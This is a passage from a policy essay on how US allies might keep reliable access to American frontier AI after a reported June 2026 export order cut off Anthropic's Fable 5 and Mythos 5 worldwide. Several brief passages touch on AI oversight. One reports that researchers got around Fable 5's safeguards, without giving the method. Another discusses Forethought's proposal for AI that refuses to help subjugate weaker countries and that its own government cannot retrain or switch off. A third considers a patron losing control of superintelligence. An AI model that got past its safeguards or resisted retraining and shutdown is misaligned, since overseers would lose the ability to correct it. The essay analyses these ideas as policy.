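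They also consider letting groups of states veto new training runs or disable one another's AI chips, so that weaker states have enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share. But a veto, like Italy's key to the Jupiter missiles, can only prevent an action. It would not keep an ally's own access running, so an ally worried mainly about being cut off would do better with a copy of the model.

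A leading state would probably prefer to give up less. It could offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI will not threaten other countries' independence or undermine their nuclear deterrents. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers supporting such a promise by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* calls for future AI systems to refuse to help the United States or China disempower weaker countries. Allies would need some way to check that the patron had not changed the instructions or kept another model without them.

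Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that accepts such a promise and falls far behind may later be too weak to ask for anything better, so it may prefer to bargain for real power while it still has leverage. Germany and Japan could do this as long as American companies need their chipmaking equipment and materials. Italy is not on O'Keefe's list of key suppliers, so it would probably have to bargain through the European Union.

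## What happened when Washington cut allies off from advanced AI in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and that night the company switched them off for everyone. Some American organisations got the less restricted model back two weeks later, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September. The order made no exception for allies, so it applied equally to German and Russian officers.

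### Europe waits for Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that most of the first partners were American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was one of the few foreign organisations with early access.

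By mid-May, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered European authorities its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best testers and as few leaks as possible, and that the EU's AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". Washington also opposed wider access, so Anthropic's caution is probably only part of the explanation.

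Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use the model, but the agency could not do so until September. The German Marshall Fund reports an agreement in early June, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey date ENISA's access to 2 June, when the agency had at most an agreement.

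### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models kept working, which gave most customers an alternative.

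On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith 2026). The permission also covered their foreign employees. A German engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at one of these companies, but not at a German bank.

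Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German Marshall Fund also dates the return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Anthropic and reporting at the time support 26 June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes final terms that included an improved safeguard and commitments to give the American government earlier access to new models, report misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Commerce can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

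The end of the controls changed little at first for foreign users of Mythos 5. On the day Commerce lifted them, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its international Glasswing partners could regain access. Washington evidently had a say over foreign access even without a formal order.

### Why did Washington do it?

Lutnick's first letter cited export regulations but did not mention cybersecurity, Gizmodo found. The usual explanation is that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same things in its own tests. It had an obvious interest in that result, but the government let Fable 5 return within three weeks.

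*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the issue with the company.

Other observers suspect that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. But OpenAI also had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June because of government concerns, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. The quarrel may better explain why the deadline was so short than why the order was issued.

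A ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for weak safeguards, since an American criminal could exploit them just as well. It makes more sense as a response to fears of Chinese copying. But officials may have chosen export law because it let them act the same day, and export law mainly controls what foreigners receive. An ally that cannot tell which reason was decisive will find it hard to predict the next order.

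### A law about shipments

Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Lawfare, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days before that order, President Trump had issued an executive order on AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory government licensing.

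Export law also covers foreigners in the United States. If a company shows a controlled blueprint to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the order finds this a serious legal difficulty. Users receive the models' answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves, which Anthropic does not give to anyone. The essay suggests that Commerce could, in principle, have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. Reddie also points out that, oddly, these restrictions have so far not applied to models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can contain such models once they are public.

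In June, one letter cut off every user in the world within hours. This suggests that export controls can stop access without a physical chokepoint, at least when a model runs on its developer's servers. The R Street Institute argues instead that controls work only where such chokepoints exist, such as equipment that inspectors can track by serial number. The June controls still failed, because they could not separate allies from adversaries, or even foreigners from Americans.

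Hoefer also notes that Commerce has not published a standard for deciding which models to restrict. It might restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have stayed online if Anthropic's tests were right. Commerce might instead restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other tools offer the same ability, and nearly every frontier model could then face an order. The second rule is easier to administer, so an agency short of technical staff may end up using it.

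### How allies responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on particular models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said two days after the order, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. He reportedly gave G7 leaders a similar warning.

The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 1 July that he looked forward to "intensifying" the talks with Anthropic and that the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels expected Washington to ask for changes to EU technology rules.

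Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security. Most of the sharper comments came from politicians who had no part in the negotiations. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, partly blamed Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building its own models.

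The United Arab Emirates asked for a say in such decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that both sides apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". West Germany and Italy wanted something similar from the Nuclear Planning Group.

In Japan, the order worried Masaaki Taira, who leads the governing party's work on cybersecurity. He told Takenaka, in *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense*, that oil importers could manage for a few months if a blockade closed the Strait of Hormuz, but an order to take Fable 5 offline stops access immediately. He still thinks Japanese companies have almost no chance of matching the largest American models. While the ban was in force, Sakana AI in Tokyo and a company in Beijing each launched what they presented as an alternative, according to Constantin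 (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*.

The White House defended its policy as a balance between innovation and security concerns that "affect both the United States and our allies". Hoefer gives a better argument for acting early: nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. That is a strong reason to stop someone from copying a model's weights, but a weaker reason to restrict ordinary use of a hosted model. The company can cut off a suspicious user later, though it cannot take back what the user has already learned.

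The Council on Foreign Relations article argues the opposite, citing American interests. American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so a flaw that Japanese engineers cannot find could also endanger American forces.

### Signing up anyway

In late June, while foreigners still had no access to either model, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing power for AI. Japan and South Korea already belonged to it, and France had at first opposed the EU joining, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

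The Europeans gave Washington something it wanted and, as far as the public record shows, did not get Mythos 5 in return. They may have had good reasons to sign, since they too depend on China for critical minerals, and it might have been foolish to risk cooperation on chips over a ban that could end any day. But Washington could reasonably conclude that it can cut off a model without losing European cooperation on other matters. In the earlier model of a selfish patron, the patron loses little by breaking a promise if the ally soon comes back, and here the allies moved closer to Washington before the order had ended.

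A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments were concluding that they would work with "the U.S. ecosystem" where they could and build alternatives to what they could not get.

Washington may try to limit that second course. In August Reuters reported that a draft State Department letter said partners could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a new AI organisation led by China. Brookings points out that the draft never names China and that its wording could also cover a joint project between countries such as Germany and Japan. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

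### Was there a promise to break?

The United States had not guaranteed any ally continued access to frontier AI, so it broke no guarantee in June. The closest thing to a guarantee was Anthropic's agreement with ENISA, a company's promise that it eventually kept in part. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a formal guarantee would hold up, just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine is weak evidence of how NATO's would. A president who had publicly promised Germany or Japan access would at least have had to explain why he was withdrawing it.

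The order showed that Washington could withdraw access from everyone at once. Anthropic publicly disputed the government's reasons but complied the same evening.

The cutoff hit Americans just as hard as allies, so the way access returned shows more about the allies' standing. Selected American institutions waited 14 days for Mythos 5, and ENISA waited 90. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of ENISA's delay came from negotiations that had begun before the order. Leicht thinks officials did not seriously consider allies on 12 June, but that is less of an excuse for their decision on 26 June. By then they had had two weeks to decide whom to trust, and the organisations they approved were American.

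### Who has had access since

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA did not get it. Partners in Project Glasswing had used the Mythos models to find at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems between April and July.

Anthropic also did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw a wider "protectionist" shift among American companies. Anthropic has not explained the decision, so it is unclear whether the company or the US government was responsible.

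OpenAI has been more open with both bodies. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, and ENISA was testing it by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). There seems to be no public record of an allied government agency using Google's restricted models.

| Body | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
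|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA (EU) | Testing since September | No access in September | Testing in September |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Tested | No access in September | Tested before release |
| CERT-In (India) | Has a Mythos model, version not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

India is not under the American nuclear umbrella, but it belongs to Pax Silica. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, is using Mythos only for small experiments because it does not want to send sensitive government data to servers it does not control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. CERT-In would still have this concern even if its access to Mythos were reliable.

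In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the top level is for organisations that test power grids, interbank networks and similar systems, and that Anthropic reviews each applicant with the American government. Existing Glasswing members keep the models they use without a new review. An allied agency that wants a newer model will therefore probably need Washington's approval.

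What a user can do with the same model depends heavily on the level of access. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated cyber operations, with 50 trials at each of three settings. Its safeguards blocked all 50 trials for a user outside the programme and 46 at the lowest level. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An ally could therefore have access to Opus 5.5 and still be unable to use it for most of this work.

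Commerce issued a new rule on advanced computing in November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences to send certain advanced chips and servers to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The rule covers chips and the computing power they provide, so it does not set a standard for restricting a model, which Hoefer found missing in June.

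## Could allies secure lasting access to a patron's AI?

No ally has a guaranteed right to use American frontier AI, and the June 2026 order showed that access can end within hours. Chatham House says middle powers can either align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or coordinate with each other. Proposals so far range from supply contracts with American companies to a $500 billion attempt to build a rival model. The proposals that rely most on the patron cost the least, but they are also the easiest for the patron to undo.

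### Data centres in exchange for access

Running an AI model for millions of users takes many chips, and American companies are short of them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants allies to build data centres and offer the capacity to these companies. In return, the companies would guarantee the allies access "at least at parity with the US commercial market", he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about AI. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his proposals, advises allies to make these deals with the companies rather than the US government.

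American bases in Japan also give the United States its own reason to protect the country. Similarly, a data centre in Germany that ran American models would give an American company something to lose if Washington ended Germany's access to them, because the German government could cut off the electricity.

However, a promise of equal commercial access would have done little for Germany in June. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too, so it would not have broken the promise. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, so the promise would not have covered it when Washington let selected American organisations use it again. An ally that wants AI for its cyber defences would need a contract that included restricted models, and even then the company could not promise that its government would not interfere.

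The United Arab Emirates has come closest to testing the idea. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme, and Chatham House credits it with winning substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. But Leicht thinks the Emirates could not ask for much, because it was hard enough to persuade Washington to let them have the chips. The June order applied to Emiratis along with all other foreigners, but it did not really test the Stargate bargain, because it covered only Anthropic's models and the main company behind Stargate is OpenAI.

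Germany would also have trouble building the data centres in time. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the project's value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, the slowest of the ten. The comparison did not include Italy, which has no publicly known major AI computing cluster.

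Germany can at least do something about this problem, and shortening the wait would give it something valuable to offer an AI company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and grid connections over subsidies. Germany has built energy infrastructure quickly before. During the 2022 energy crisis, it built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months.

### What a contract could cover

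Losing access altogether is only one of three dangers to an ally that Leicht describes in *Import Imperatives*, which suggests a different remedy for each. A supplier might raise its prices or withhold its best model, so the ally should be able to switch to another. A supplier might ration computing power, as oil producers sometimes ration oil, so the ally should buy from data centres in several countries and build some of its own. A supplier might also cut the ally off, so Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker model from a friendly company, such as Mistral, as a fallback.

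He thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for this, because young companies often change their prices and products. He would prefer long-term agreements in which governments and developers set the terms for a whole economy. The nearest example he can find is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

Washington has its own reasons to want such agreements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, urges the United States to become the world's main AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. Under its plan, the government would organise American exporters into groups, help them find foreign customers and finance some projects, concentrating on treaty allies and on important countries in the Global South that have not chosen a side. The White House has started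 a similar AI export programme, which the Atlantic Council says offers loans, technical volunteers and a scheme to combine foreign AI companies' products with American ones. These measures would help allies buy American AI, but they would not stop Washington from cutting them off.

It could even make a cutoff more tempting. In the earlier example of a selfish patron, the ally was safest if it could leave for good. The export plan aims to establish American technology before alternatives appear, so an ally that accepted it would find leaving harder every year. Supporters can reply that the United States would also come to depend on its allies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, because no Western market is large enough alone. That is a good reason for Washington to treat its allies well, but it helps them only if officials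 consider it, and Leicht doubts they did in June.

### Leverage from chipmaking equipment

Allies could also threaten to withhold something the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips. In "The Moonshot", Leicht calls a coordinated version of this threat a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped selling AI chips to the allies, they would stop supplying the machines, materials and memory that American companies need. He proposes it to protect an allied AI project, but allies could make the same threat to protect their access to American models.

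This is deterrence by punishment aimed at the patron, and it has the usual credibility problem. A ban on new machines would not stop Americans from using the chips they already have. The damage to the United States would build over several years, while the ally could lose its models the same day. The Dutch would also sacrifice sales by one of their most valuable companies. Brookings points out that American export rules already reach some foreign chipmaking equipment because it contains American technology, so Washington has a way to retaliate.

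Leicht accepts that such threats usually have limited use. He thinks this one might work because many countries would make it together and ask for very little, and because it would frighten Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Nvidia wants many customers and has considerable influence in Washington. His argument is plausible for a demand that Nvidia likes, such as permission to keep selling chips, but Nvidia would have much less reason to fight for Germany's access to a restricted Anthropic model.

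### A joint project led by the United States

An ally might be safer as a part-owner than as a customer. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States, its allies and private companies develop frontier AI together.

The governments would first agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. They would then train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster with each new generation of chips, every one or two years. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, so private developers would have to join it or settle for smaller models. The members might eventually let rivals such as China inspect some of the work in return for similar openness.

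Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send its weights to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that sends reactor fuel to power stations under inspection. If an organisation in Germany held the weights, the United States could not switch the model off overnight, though it could still withhold the next version.

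The United States would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but they would probably not have a vote. Italy had a similar position through its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, and the larger powers settled the Euromissile question without it. Belfield compares this to the F-35, which several allies helped pay for but the United States received first.

His plan would also concentrate power, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" in his words. He worries mainly about misuse and lost innovation, but allies would also have to worry about losing alternative suppliers. When Europeans lost access to Anthropic's models in June, they could still use OpenAI's security model. With only one American project, they would have had no other American supplier.

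Belfield replies that rising costs are already reducing the number of developers, and that a project with several governments watching would be harder to misuse in secret. The second argument is strong, but the first is weaker for now because several American companies still compete at the frontier.

The United States might refuse to include its allies. Belfield thinks they could then threaten to build a joint project without it, but he doubts that Japan or South Korea would dare, since both rely on American protection against China. In 2024, he also doubted that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to replace America's. France has since made an offer to Germany and six other European countries, so Germany may now have slightly more freedom to bargain over AI, but Japan and Italy have no such offer.

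### Turning to China, and other threats

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, has published a more drastic plan. It starts from the worry that a country with no alternative to American AI depends on American goodwill, whatever contracts it has signed. Some of its suggestions are fairly ordinary. Allies could use American AI so widely that the companies come to depend on their business, or they could buy large stakes in those companies in return for access once the companies list on the stock market.

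The essay's main suggestion is that allies should be willing to turn to China, the only other source of frontier AI. If Washington refused them access and Beijing offered it, they would send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The essay admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

Turning to China would provoke the United States far more than West Germany's 1963 treaty with France did, and American threats soon led the Bundestag to qualify even that treaty. The move would be especially strange for Japan, which needs the American umbrella largely because of China and would be strengthening the country it most fears.

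An ally could more believably threaten to run Chinese models that anyone can download. This would take business from American companies without giving China any new machines, but the ally's best access would still depend on what Chinese companies chose to publish.

Forethought also suggests that allies might eventually demand a way to disable American data centres, for use if the United States broke its promise of access. The aim would be to stop Washington from accepting allied chips, building a dominant AI and then abandoning the bargain. Unlike Italy's key to the Jupiter missiles, this power would let an ally punish its patron.

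Disabling the data centres might be close to an act of war against the country whose nuclear weapons protect the ally. Suppose losing access would do Germany 20 units of harm. Disabling the data centres would not restore access, and the retaliation would do another 50. Germany would be better off accepting the loss, and the US government would know it. De Gaulle doubted the American nuclear promise for much the same reason.

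A switch that both sides had agreed on in advance would be more credible. It might work automatically, for example if the chips stopped unless the allies renewed a digital licence. The United States would then find it harder to justify retaliating, because it would have accepted the penalty. But it would have to agree to the switch while it still needed the allies, and it would worry that a fault or a hacker could shut down its data centres.

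The last idea is to build AI that refuses to help the United States or China subjugate weaker countries. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the electronic locks on American bombs in Europe, which also build a rule into the weapon. But the AI's rule would have to restrain the president rather than enforce his wishes as the locks do.

Supporters can argue that the United States would give up little. It could still grow rich and defend itself, and would lose only the ability to conquer its allies, which it presumably does not want to do anyway. Making the rule permanent would be difficult, because the government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build another without the rule. The essay concedes that handing so much control to a machine might seem insane to Americans, and it compares checking the arrangement to predicting who would win a civil war. Allies could ask for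 something smaller now, such as to see the instructions that govern models used by the American government. This would not bind anyone, but it would show allies what those models have been told to do.

### AI latency

An ally can instead prepare to manage without the patron for a while. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, want Europe to build AI latency, modelled on the nuclear latency of countries such as Japan, while continuing to use the best American models. They consider full independence unaffordable, citing an estimate that a complete set of European digital technology would require $300 billion and a decade of investment.

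Their plan has five parts:

- a permanent laboratory that adapts the best open models, as Singapore does with its SEA-LION programme
- shared data and computers on European soil
- enough engineers who understand every stage of building a model
- governments that buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers
- an agreed trigger for producing a substitute at full speed

They would start with a few willing countries, because getting all of Europe to agree might take too long. Each would contribute an existing strength. France has Mistral, for instance, and Germany has an agency that is good at maintaining software.

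Latency depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put the gap at about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. More recent scores are hard to convert into months, but they show a clear gap. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open model.

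Xiaomi and the makers of the two open models just behind its own are all Chinese, so a European fallback would probably start from Chinese models. China cannot take back weights that Europeans have already downloaded, but its companies could stop publishing new ones, and the fallback would then quickly become outdated. American officials might also stop American companies from releasing open models once those models became dangerous enough.

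Leicht objects to any plan in which an ally settles for a model somewhat behind the frontier. He argues that a weaker model won't help much if the best ones are vital to security and Washington keeps them to itself, and that the ally should just buy the best models if Washington doesn't restrict them.

Leicht's objection leaves out temporary cutoffs, the only kind so far. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A hospital or tax office that could switch to an open model would have lost some quality but kept working. Leicht's own advice to keep Mistral as a fallback makes sense for the same reason. His objection is much stronger for cyber defence, where even a slightly older model can leave the defender exposed.

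The June episode also suggests that some parts of the plan matter more than others. Practice in changing suppliers would have helped that night, but the agreed trigger would not have, because training a substitute would have taken far longer than 19 days.

A trigger would be more useful in a long cutoff, but allies might struggle to agree on one. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which could apply to sudden export restrictions or the loss of a service that critical industries need. But even Article 5 lets each member decide how to respond. Several European governments joined Pax Silica during the June ban, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing that week to declare an emergency against the United States.

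### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, think it is unacceptable for other countries either to depend on American or Chinese AI or to fall behind. They want a group of these countries to pool their computers, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. Members would decide together how to train the models, and each would have guaranteed access.

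France, West Germany and Italy tried something similar with nuclear weapons in 1957, until de Gaulle decided that France alone should control its bomb. Sharing a model should be easier because every member could run its own copy without asking the others, whereas only one government can decide to fire a given missile.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to that plan, add that a partnership would give its members some influence over safety as well as access. It could reward a model for honesty, for example, and would be under less commercial pressure to hurry. They also explain how distributed training might overcome Europe's shortage of large sites. Data centres in different countries can work on one model, so no single site has to power all the chips. But engineers have not yet shown that the newest of these methods work for the largest models, and the methods do not increase the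 supply of chips.

The main doubt is about the project's size. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars. They relied partly on five planned European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun and that the European Commission had postponed its formal call for proposals. They expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, more than twice the Oxford plan's forecast for American companies' spending in 2025.

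Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says his numbers could be well off, but thinks they are roughly the right size.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, and secure data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Researchers and other staff | $65 billion |
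| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The five gigafactories would provide only about a sixth of these chips. The Oxford plan argues that good ideas can make up for fewer chips, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier for much less money. Leicht thinks the low costs quoted for such models are misleading because they leave out the experiments and failed attempts before the final training run. He seems right about the accounting. A new method could still prove his estimate wrong, but an American company with plenty of compute would probably be the first to find it or the quickest to copy it.

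The project might be easier to pay for than to protect from American pressure. Spending $500 billion over four years would take roughly half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht considers most likely. But although the model is meant to reduce dependence on America, building it would require American chips and, at first, American coding agents. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said he would expect Washington to retaliate in other areas too, such as tariffs or intelligence sharing.

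He does not expect Japan to join, because it needs American security guarantees too much. Germany and Italy could take part through the EU, but they also rely on the umbrella, so the same pressure would work on them. France avoided this problem when it built a nuclear force against American wishes. It kept American protection partly because defending West Germany without defending France would have made little sense, a geographical advantage that an AI project lacks.

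Leicht wants members to commit most of their money irreversibly, so that Washington could not easily buy one of them off. He concedes that "none of this will happen", because cautious governments will not stake so much on a speculative technology. He told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price.

### The Vassal's Wager

Every arrangement that relies on the patron assumes that the patron will keep needing its allies. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power sides with a superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty after the superpower wins a decisive advantage through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). An ally could not enforce a contract against such a patron, because it would have no useful threat left and chipmaking equipment would no longer give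 it leverage.

The patron would also have to win the AI race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war with a rival that feared losing. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning, an 80% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding war and a 70% chance of treating its allies decently afterwards. If these outcomes are independent, the ally's chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 27%.

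That figure makes the wager look worse than it is, because an ally that refused it would still face some of these risks. If the United States lost control of a superintelligence, Italy would suffer whether or not it had signed an access agreement. The figure should be compared with Italy's chances if it stayed out, which might be no better.

But allies that offer data centres in exchange for access would give American companies more computing power, which might speed up the race and make the dangers worse. The same paper therefore recommends that middle powers make a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, even if the superpowers do not cooperate at first. This would address the danger more directly than any access deal. However, the countries signing it would not be the ones building the technology, and they would need leverage that they have so far been reluctant to use.

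The wager is a decisive objection only if AI takes over most AI research, so that the leader's models improve the next ones faster than anyone else can catch up. Leicht reports that AI agents already write and run much of the code at leading laboratories, though people still supply most of the ideas. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow progress, and better research would not immediately fix that.

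The lead must also turn into economic and military power before others can copy it. Leicht gives the example of a company that learns of a new material three months before its European rivals. If the product takes 24 months to manufacture, the head start hardly matters. If automated factories cut that to three months, the company could be selling its product before its rivals had started making theirs, and could use what it learned to design the next one.

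The last condition is that nobody can stop the leader. Forethought advises middle powers to keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, because these would give them some leverage even against a rival with superintelligence. Britain and France could do this, but Germany, Japan and Italy have no nuclear forces, and the American umbrella would not protect them if the United States were the threat.

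If any of these conditions fails, advantages will probably be temporary and the patron will still need customers, factories and allies. Much of AI's value may then go to the owners of the factories, expertise and trusted brands it works with, most of which are outside the United States. In that case, the sensible policy is to buy from several suppliers, get better at using AI and keep a fallback. An ally using a model one generation behind would lose some efficiency but not its independence, and a $500 billion project would be poor value.

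A small chance of permanent dominance could still change the calculation. Suppose the chance is 10%, and an allied project has a 30% chance of protecting its members from it. The project would then have a 3% chance of preventing dominance that would otherwise have occurred. At a cost of $500 billion, it would be worth building only if the members valued their independence at more than about $17 trillion, somewhat less than the EU produces in a year. Many people would value permanent independence more highly than that, so the case for the project depends mostly on whether 10% and 30% are realistic. Nobody knows, and an ally that waits for better evidence may have much less to bargain with by then.
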